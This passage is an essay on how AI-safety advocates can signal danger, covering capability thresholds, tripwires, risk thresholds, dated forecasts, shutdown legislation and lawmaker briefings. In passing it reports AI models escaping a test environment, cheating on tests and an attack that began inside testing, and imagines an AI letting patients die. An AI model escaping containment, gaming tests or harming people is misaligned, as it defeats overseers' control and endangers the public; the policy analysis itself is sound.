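Google has used a similar alarm in its own safety policy. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks. Google said that a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and that it had sped up its work on safeguards. Because the threshold was an early warning, the alarm wasn't false just because no disaster followed. But Google alone decided where to set the threshold, whether the model had passed it and what to do.

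The two levels still have to be far enough apart to leave time for a response. OpenAI's models took seven months to go from High to Critical in cybersecurity. A company can add safeguards in that time, but few parliaments could pass a law. So the formula for low lines also applies to a yellow line, with the red line replacing the point where danger begins.

### If-then commitments and tripwires

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, has focused on what should happen when a line is crossed. In an if-then commitment, a developer names a capability and the safeguards it must have in place if a model acquires that capability, and promises to delay the model's release or further development if the safeguards are not ready. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by late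 that year.

Karnofsky calls the capability in such a commitment a tripwire. As Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, noted, companies had published tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them. He proposed five criteria:

- A model with the capability would pose a plausible threat to society.
- Reducing the risk could require difficult safeguards.
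- Without them, the damage could be very high. He looked for a real possibility of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might appear fairly soon.

These criteria discourage setting lines too low. Karnofsky counts delays to useful AI as a downside, so a tripwire has to prevent enough damage to justify the delay. If a cheap fix exists, he thinks developers should apply it as soon as the danger seems at all plausible, so no line is needed. He also considers how society might respond. For example, banks that saw early cases of AI-enabled fraud might improve their detection before losses became very large.

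The last criterion keeps a line from being set too high. Karnofsky avoids speculating about AI that can do anything and mostly considers abilities that some human experts already have, asking what would happen if many people could use copies of such an expert. One of his six tripwires, the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, is close to the threshold that Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed.

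To make the wording testable, Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that researchers could run in practice. Developers can use cheaper tests first, because a model that fails an easy prerequisite would also fail the hard test. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability, since laboratory results may not carry over to the real world. But no practical test would remain to show that, so he would assume a strong possibility of danger and act. This settles in advance how to treat the remaining doubt, which companies have otherwise decided case by case.

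He admitted that his proposals lacked detailed evidence and might be wrong. But he argued that companies weren't waiting for a consensus before building more powerful systems, so they shouldn't wait for one before planning safeguards. Thorough research could take years, and by then prevention might be harder or impossible. Early versions of his proposals would also give companies and government institutes experience with tests and safeguards that could later inform regulation.

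That is a good reason to publish a rough line, but it also gives companies an excuse to change one that has become inconvenient. Manheim's reservoir managers could have said they were refining an early version. The date of a change helps to distinguish refinement from excuse. A developer that raises a threshold a year before any model approaches it is probably learning, while one that raises it the week a model arrives has much more to explain. Advocates could ask companies to set their revision dates in advance.

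### Limits on risk itself

Capability thresholds don't specify how much risk people will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests stating this directly, as a probability and severity of harm. For example, a company might promise that releasing a model will raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points.

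Other industries already do this. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Tse and colleagues use the same labels for their red and green zones but give no probabilities.

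A risk threshold makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing how much money a model could make. It also gives different dangers a common measure, so safety budgets can go where they prevent the most harm. And it doesn't commit developers to a particular safeguard that might become outdated.

A limit on estimated risk is hard to apply because nobody can estimate AI risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues also warn that such a limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Someone would have to decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty.

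They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Companies could also compare risk estimates directly with the risk thresholds, as one consideration among several. Risk estimates alone should not determine the decision in either case, at least until they improve. This position is more cautious than that of Segerie, who defended an arbitrary limit as long as developers had to stop there.

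### One danger under all three designs

One example is the fear that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon. The first yellow line below and the probability in the last row are illustrations, while the other two lines follow published wording.

| Line | What crosses it | Who measures | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | A model solves problems in laboratory work as well as a specialist | Developer or outside laboratory | Developer | Stronger safeguards and a limited release |
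| Red | A model lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents | Developer or outside laboratory | Developer | Suspension until the risk is under control |
| Tripwire | A model can advise a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic weapon | Developer, with a limit eval | Developer | Safeguards, or a delay until they are ready |
| Risk threshold | A release adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack | Developer's risk analysts | Managers or a regulator | More safeguards and a new estimate, weighed with other evidence |

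AI has probably passed the yellow line already. The AI Security Institute reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The red line has the same weakness as the Beijing wording, since it doesn't say how much a model must lower the barriers. On a strict reading, a model that crosses the yellow line has also crossed the red one.

The tripwire is easier to test. In Karnofsky's limit eval, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Companies seldom run such a test. In 2025 several of them added safeguards while still unsure whether their models could help an amateur make such a weapon, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026).

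The risk threshold needs some arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year seriously try to make such a weapon, and that safeguards stop 95 percent of them from getting the model's help. Suppose too that the help raises a person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The added yearly risk is

20 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. The company could meet the limit by improving its safeguards until they stop 99.5 percent of attempts. If it let people download the model, they could strip the safeguards out, and the risk would rise to 20 × 0.001, or 1 in 50. Tse and colleagues make the same argument without numbers. They would treat a downloadable model as having crossed a misuse threshold at a lower level of ability than one that stays on a company's servers.

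Koessler and colleagues would also work backwards to a capability threshold. With safeguards that stop 95 percent of attempts, the company could accept a model that raises the chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. No experiment could directly detect an increase that small. Even to show with 95 percent confidence that a success rate is below 0.01 percent, about 30,000 novices would have to try and all fail. Researchers would have to use something like a limit eval instead.

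The result also depends heavily on guesses. If an analyst assumed the help added 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, the estimate would drop to 1 in 10,000 and the company could release the model. Nobody could prove the analyst wrong, which is a strong reason not to base the decision on the estimate alone.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) pointed out that even a company's honest estimate covers only that company's risk, while the public bears the risk from all of them. If ten companies each added a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total would be about 1 in 1,000 a year.

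### Whether several levels blur the message

The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed supported tiered thresholds, but they were thinking about how companies manage risk. A campaign has to get the public's attention, and a mid-level warning is easy to ignore. The United States had a five-colour terrorism alert scale from 2002 to 2011, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, so people could do little with the warning.

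The same could happen with AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory put most models in the yellow zone for persuasion, and its framework called for controlled release of such models. But 13 of the 18 models were already free to download, so nobody could control their release. If most new models are yellow for years and companies sell them anyway, people will learn the same lesson from yellow lines that Manheim fears they learn from red ones.

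Weather forecasters attach a different action to each level of tornado alert, so the levels don't compete. A watch means that conditions could produce a tornado and people should stay alert. A warning means that someone has seen a tornado or radar indicates one, and people should take shelter. A yellow line for AI also needs its own action, such as an independent test within 30 days. A campaign can then report whether the test happened.

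Tse and colleagues' version would be harder to explain to the public. They argue that a threshold also depends on how well a society can absorb harm, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. This is sensible, because better defences reduce the danger, but it means nobody can tell from the model alone whether it has crossed the line.

Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing a new model with tools that are already cheap and available, since a model that only matches them adds little risk. Under that rule, each dangerous release makes the next one look safer. They recognise that small increases can add up across releases, and want developers to review the threshold periodically. A red line at a fixed level of ability would avoid this problem, though it might forbid models that no longer add any danger.

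### Whether an advocate can write the "then"

Most if-then commitments come from companies, which set the condition and carry out the response themselves. Advocates can write "if a model does this, governments must halt its release", but that is a demand the governments may never have agreed to.

In June 2026 the US government had the opposite problem. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government barred non-citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not tell citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Late in June the government also had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

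No published line had called for either step. Hashim wrote in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that officials were acting "without any defined standards or benchmarks", but thought it good that they were acting at all. Anthropic asked for consistent standards, and the White House was reportedly speeding up its work on standards. Campaigners who had written a testable condition for action could have offered it to officials who were looking for one.

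Advocates can also work with a company. In 2024, Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, spoke of an urgent need to "broker consensus" on red lines, in remarks the organization published. Writing a framework with Z.AI is one way to do that. In August 2026, citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the full model only after safety tests. This was three months before the framework came out, so the framework may have described existing practice more than changed it. Companies are also unlikely to endorse a line that would stop them.

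Advocates without a partner can still commit to actions of their own if a line is crossed. A campaign could promise to publish a draft law within a week of the AI Security Institute reporting a certain result, and to ask each member of a parliamentary committee for a yes or no. It could then name any members who refuse. It could also promise to withdraw its support from any company that releases the model without the agreed safeguards. These promises are much weaker than a halt, but the campaign can keep them, and every crossing would have at least one visible consequence.

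### Who checks

In almost every row of the biological weapons table, the developer both measures the danger and decides what to do about it. Newman and colleagues objected to this in Google's case and wanted independent bodies to help set and verify the thresholds. They pointed out that food and drug manufacturers don't have the final word on the safety of their own products. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk, though they encourage companies to start experimenting.

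Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must set measurable thresholds for each systemic risk and explain how these guide their decisions, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). But the companies still choose the thresholds.

Outsiders without legal power can at least measure the risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models from American, Chinese and French companies, and Concordia AI runs a public platform that tracks risk over time. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reported that over one year the platform's highest risk scores rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks and 50 percent for loss of control. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, announced that several models had crossed a "key threshold" on the platform.

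An advocate who draws a line can therefore name an outside evaluator beforehand and agree to accept its result. That would have shortened the dispute over the Fudan paper, whose researchers both chose the test and announced that the line had been crossed. But naming an evaluator doesn't give outsiders access to models that companies use only internally.

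## Signals that do not depend on a line

Even with graded lines and written consequences, someone still has to choose a level and decide when a system has reached it. Advocates can also warn people without drawing a line. They can publish dated forecasts, prepare for the next incident, ask governments to build the means of stopping AI, or explain the whole danger to lawmakers in person.

### Forecasts with a date

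An advocate can register a prediction by publishing, before the outcome is known, what they expect to happen, by when, and how likely they think it is. A forecast doesn't require a government to act, so government inaction can't discredit it. An advocate whose forecasts keep coming true has more credibility when they later ask for a law.

A LessWrong discussion of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that advocates seldom do this. One commenter joked that people would get tired of warning shots because there would be so many, with OpenAI promising each time that it had finally fixed the problem. Another, who was trying to interest the French press in the attack, objected that an incident only becomes a warning shot if people treat it as one. This second commenter admitted to having barely reacted, because such incidents were "so terribly easy to predict".

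Someone then asked to see the prediction and said they knew of only one, by Seth Herd. The campaigner in France admitted to not having registered any, but pointed to two precedents. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown that it could escape from a closed test environment when instructed to. A month before the attack, METR had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests more than any other model it had measured. The campaigner agreed that this was easy to say afterwards, promised a list of predictions later, and went back to emailing journalists and policymakers. Including a forecast from June would have made those emails more persuasive.

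The earlier calculation about trust shows how much forecasts can change a listener's belief in an advocate. Suppose again that the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the advocate is reliable. The advocate gives a 60% chance that an AI agent will break into an outside company's systems within a year, while someone with no special insight would have said 15%. If it happens, the odds that the advocate is reliable rise by a factor of four (60/15), and the listener's belief goes from 50% to 80%. If it doesn't, the odds fall by a factor of 40/85 and belief drops to 32%. After three forecasts with these same probabilities, two correct and one wrong, belief would be 88% if the events were unrelated.

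Forecasts of minor incidents can earn trust before anyone gets hurt, which a low line can't do. In the earlier example, a harmless crossing of an early-warning line reduced belief from 50% to 48%, and only harm could raise it. The forecasts have to be surprising, though, because an advocate won't impress anyone by giving 95% to something everyone expects.

The main objection is that the danger may take a form nobody thought of. In 2025 the founder of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she had few specific predictions to offer. Self-replication had been her best candidate, but AI had already gone past it. She also worried that people who hear one scenario take it for the whole threat and miss the danger if it looks different. She would rather teach people a general view of AI risk that they can apply to whatever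 happens.

Advocates can get around part of this by forecasting a type of event. "An AI agent will damage systems outside its test" covers many scenarios that nobody has imagined. One participant in the LessWrong discussion came close to making another such forecast, expecting AI to be able to copy and maintain itself across the internet well before recursive self-improvement. A second doubted it, because a rogue model would have to compete for computing power with richer users running stronger models. Neither gave a date or named a test, both of which would be needed to show who was right.

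A correct forecast of a small incident is only weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The essayist Gwern pointed out that people often take near misses as proof of safety. Some conclude from the Cold War's false alarms that nuclear war was never likely, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon on a city since the Second World War. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post, suggests a possible remedy, in which researchers design a demonstration of dangerous AI and, before running it, ask politicians or military leaders to agree that success would require action. Officials who agree will find it harder to explain the result away. Some will refuse, but advocates learn something from that too.

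### Plans that wait for an incident

Others in the July discussion thought the incidents themselves would build support. One commenter urged an immediate pause, while warning shots were "abundant but not deadly", reasoning that more pausing would mean more warning shots, and that each would add political momentum for the next pause. That only works if people don't get tired of warning shots. OpenAI paused more broadly after the September incidents than after the July attack, which is some evidence against fatigue, at least inside the company that had the incidents.

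Before the attack, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that almost nobody was working out how to respond to an ambiguous warning shot, and argued that deciding early would protect people from panic and from reasoning their way to a convenient conclusion. A reader who found the post after the attack wrote that advocates might have been in a better position if more people had read it.

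Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants advocates to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think. After the midterm elections, he explained in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses that it would take something at least as shocking to change President Trump's mind or produce the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Willingness to act might then be 10 or 100 times greater for a few weeks, but most of the lawmakers involved would know little about AI and the public would be angry.

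The House bill that followed the July attack might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order to slow or shut down a system. But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

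The sponsors may have exempted tests on purpose, since companies would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown order. A more careful draft could exempt what happens inside a test and still cover an agent that escapes one. Moving quickly may not have caused this gap, but it hadn't gotten the bill passed by late November, when the bill was still in committee and Lieu was hoping to pass it before the Congress ended.

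The founder of PauseAI US objected to counting on warning shots. She thought it callous to hope for a disaster, and she didn't think people would readily understand what had happened. In her example, an AI that runs intensive-care machines decides to let several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on, and some people want to discuss whether those patients should have been on life support. The next such story worries people less because they have heard it before.

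She thinks a shock changes only those who already understand what it means. After seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, she quit her job in another field, and months later she started PauseAI US. Most people who saw ChatGPT did nothing similar, but she knew enough linguistics and computer science to see how few obstacles to much more powerful AI remained.

Her argument is mostly against waiting, and Wiblin isn't proposing to wait. When one reader suggested that advocates should prepare for "windows of opportunity", moments when policymakers are unusually attentive, she replied that nobody can use such moments without groundwork. She and Wiblin could still disagree about the groundwork, because Wiblin puts drafting laws first and she puts public understanding first. The campaigner in France supported her view, warning that if nobody had explained the risk of extinction, governments would respond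 to the attack by regulating hacking and leave out the loss of control. The gap in Lieu's bill is similar, because developers are likely to first see an AI slipping out of control in tests of unreleased models.

A shock can also push a government the wrong way. In 1957 most Americans were vaguely aware that Soviet science was advancing, but they weren't frightened until the launch of Sputnik. Within a year Congress passed a law that greatly increased spending on education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. An AI incident that seemed to show China ahead could easily make the United States speed up too, and a finished bill would at least give frightened lawmakers something else to vote for.

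### The ability to stop

Manheim's suggestion, that governments should become able to monitor the most capable systems and shut them down, needs neither a forecast nor an incident.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies made a similar request in *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research, explaining that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Nolan (2026), in *More than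 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as a way to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary".

That "if" probably attracted many of the signatures, much as the lack of red lines did for the Global Call. But a government can act on this request without first agreeing where the danger starts. It can pay for monitoring equipment and hire inspectors this year. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if nobody lays the groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to coordinate by much worse means.

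Companies have since done more than governments. OpenAI endorsed government-led tools, and Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with "speed limits" on self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more powerful new model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend that period, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei compared the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version.

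The letter probably caused little of this, since Amodei and Pachocki signed it and presumably held these views already. The government the signatories addressed has done less. Its September talks with China produced a channel for reporting incidents and a promise of more talks. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Republican senator John Kennedy tried and failed to advance an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. In November, California officials recommended that the state be able to halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, with court review afterwards. This needs the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

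*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers developing technology that could make a slowdown possible. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed replacing the chips that can train new models with chips that could in practice only run existing ones, for perhaps ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. People could keep using today's AI during the pause. But factories would first have to stop making training chips, so governments couldn't hold this option in reserve and use it at short notice.

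One objection is that these tools are ineffective without government enforcement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors only matter because the government can impose serious penalties, and that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Manheim made the same complaint about red lines, which this monitoring is supposed to replace.

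Another problem is that somebody still has to decide when to stop. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objected that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use one, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. Deciding when a shutdown is justified means deciding where to draw the line. Amodei's outline leaves the same question open, because he would ban unsafeguarded models above a certain level of capability and let a regulator choose the level. People would still dispute how high to set it, but the regulator would have the power to enforce its answer, which advocates drawing lines today don't have.

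Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks there isn't time for this order of events. He is at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations on an international slowdown. He believes that making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about how long this would take, companies that keep advancing while governments build the tools are using up the time those tools are meant to save.

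### Telling lawmakers the whole risk

ControlAI, the group behind the British superintelligence bill, starts by telling politicians what it fears. Gabriel Alfour, who originated the group's plan, described the approach in February in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026). He thinks most politicians and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He argued that other organisations act as if people had heard of these dangers and needed persuading, so they worry too much about looking respectable. ControlAI buys advertisements to reach the public and sends cold emails to politicians, then explains the risk and asks for binding regulation.

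Experts had told ControlAI that this would fail, because extinction was too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without embarrassment. Some advised it to talk about current problems. By Alfour's count, the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 of them supported its campaign.

That is a success rate of just under three in four, by the organisation's own count. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, and a backbencher risks little by adding a name to a campaign. Support also shrinks as the request grows. The September letter backing the bill had only a little over 70 names. But the experts had predicted that politicians couldn't hear this message at all, and 112 supporters are enough to show they were wrong.

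Meetings can also convey a more precise message than letters. A forum contributor who urged Americans to write to Congress about the July statement told them not to worry about wording, expecting staff to glance at each email and count it as support for AI regulation.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues against frank warnings. After a violent attack by someone influenced by "doomer" writing, it suggested that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn fear into political action. Private briefings seem less likely than advertisements to lead to violence, since an alarmed lawmaker can sponsor a bill. ControlAI uses both, so it has reason to give frightened members of the public something useful to do as well.

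### Compared with a low line

| Signal | Cost if nothing bad happens soon | Under gradual progress | What a government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low line | A little trust at each harmless crossing | Works, because each crossing has a date | Nothing, unless someone attaches a consequence |
| Registered prediction | Trust, if the forecast event doesn't happen | Works, because a forecaster can name the next step | Evidence about whom to believe |
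| Plans for an incident | Staff time, and drafts that go out of date | Poorly, without a shock | A bill |
| Ability to stop | Public money and the risk of misuse | Works, though few may feel any urgency | Something to build, without a rule for using it |
| Direct briefing | Some credibility, if the claims were strong | Works | Whatever the advocate asks for |

If the next few years are quiet, incident plans would lose advocates the least trust, since nobody outside the organisation needs to know that a draft exists. A registered prediction can lose more trust than a low red line, but it is the only one of these signals that can gain trust from a harmless event. ControlAI's direct briefings carry the same risk as the "brink of catastrophe" line in the earlier example, because they discuss extinction. A briefing would lose less trust if it included the chance of being wrong and a date by which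 the advocate expects to see more evidence.

Gradual progress most weakens plans that rely on an incident. One reader of the PauseAI US post thought a warning shot has to surprise people, and compared the alternative to slowly boiling a frog. A low red line gives campaigners a dated crossing to point to, and a forecaster can do the same by predicting the date. The ability to stop AI development would work however fast AI progresses, but slow progress gives a government little reason to fund it this year.

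A finished bill gives governments the clearest instructions. Forecasts give them none, and the July statement specifies what to build but not the conditions for using it. An advocate can combine these approaches. For example, a campaign could forecast that an AI agent will damage outside systems within a year, publish the bill it would want passed the week that happens, and brief the committee that would receive it. This would not require drawing a line for AI systems, though the bill would still have to define the incident it covers, as the sponsors of Lieu's bill found.
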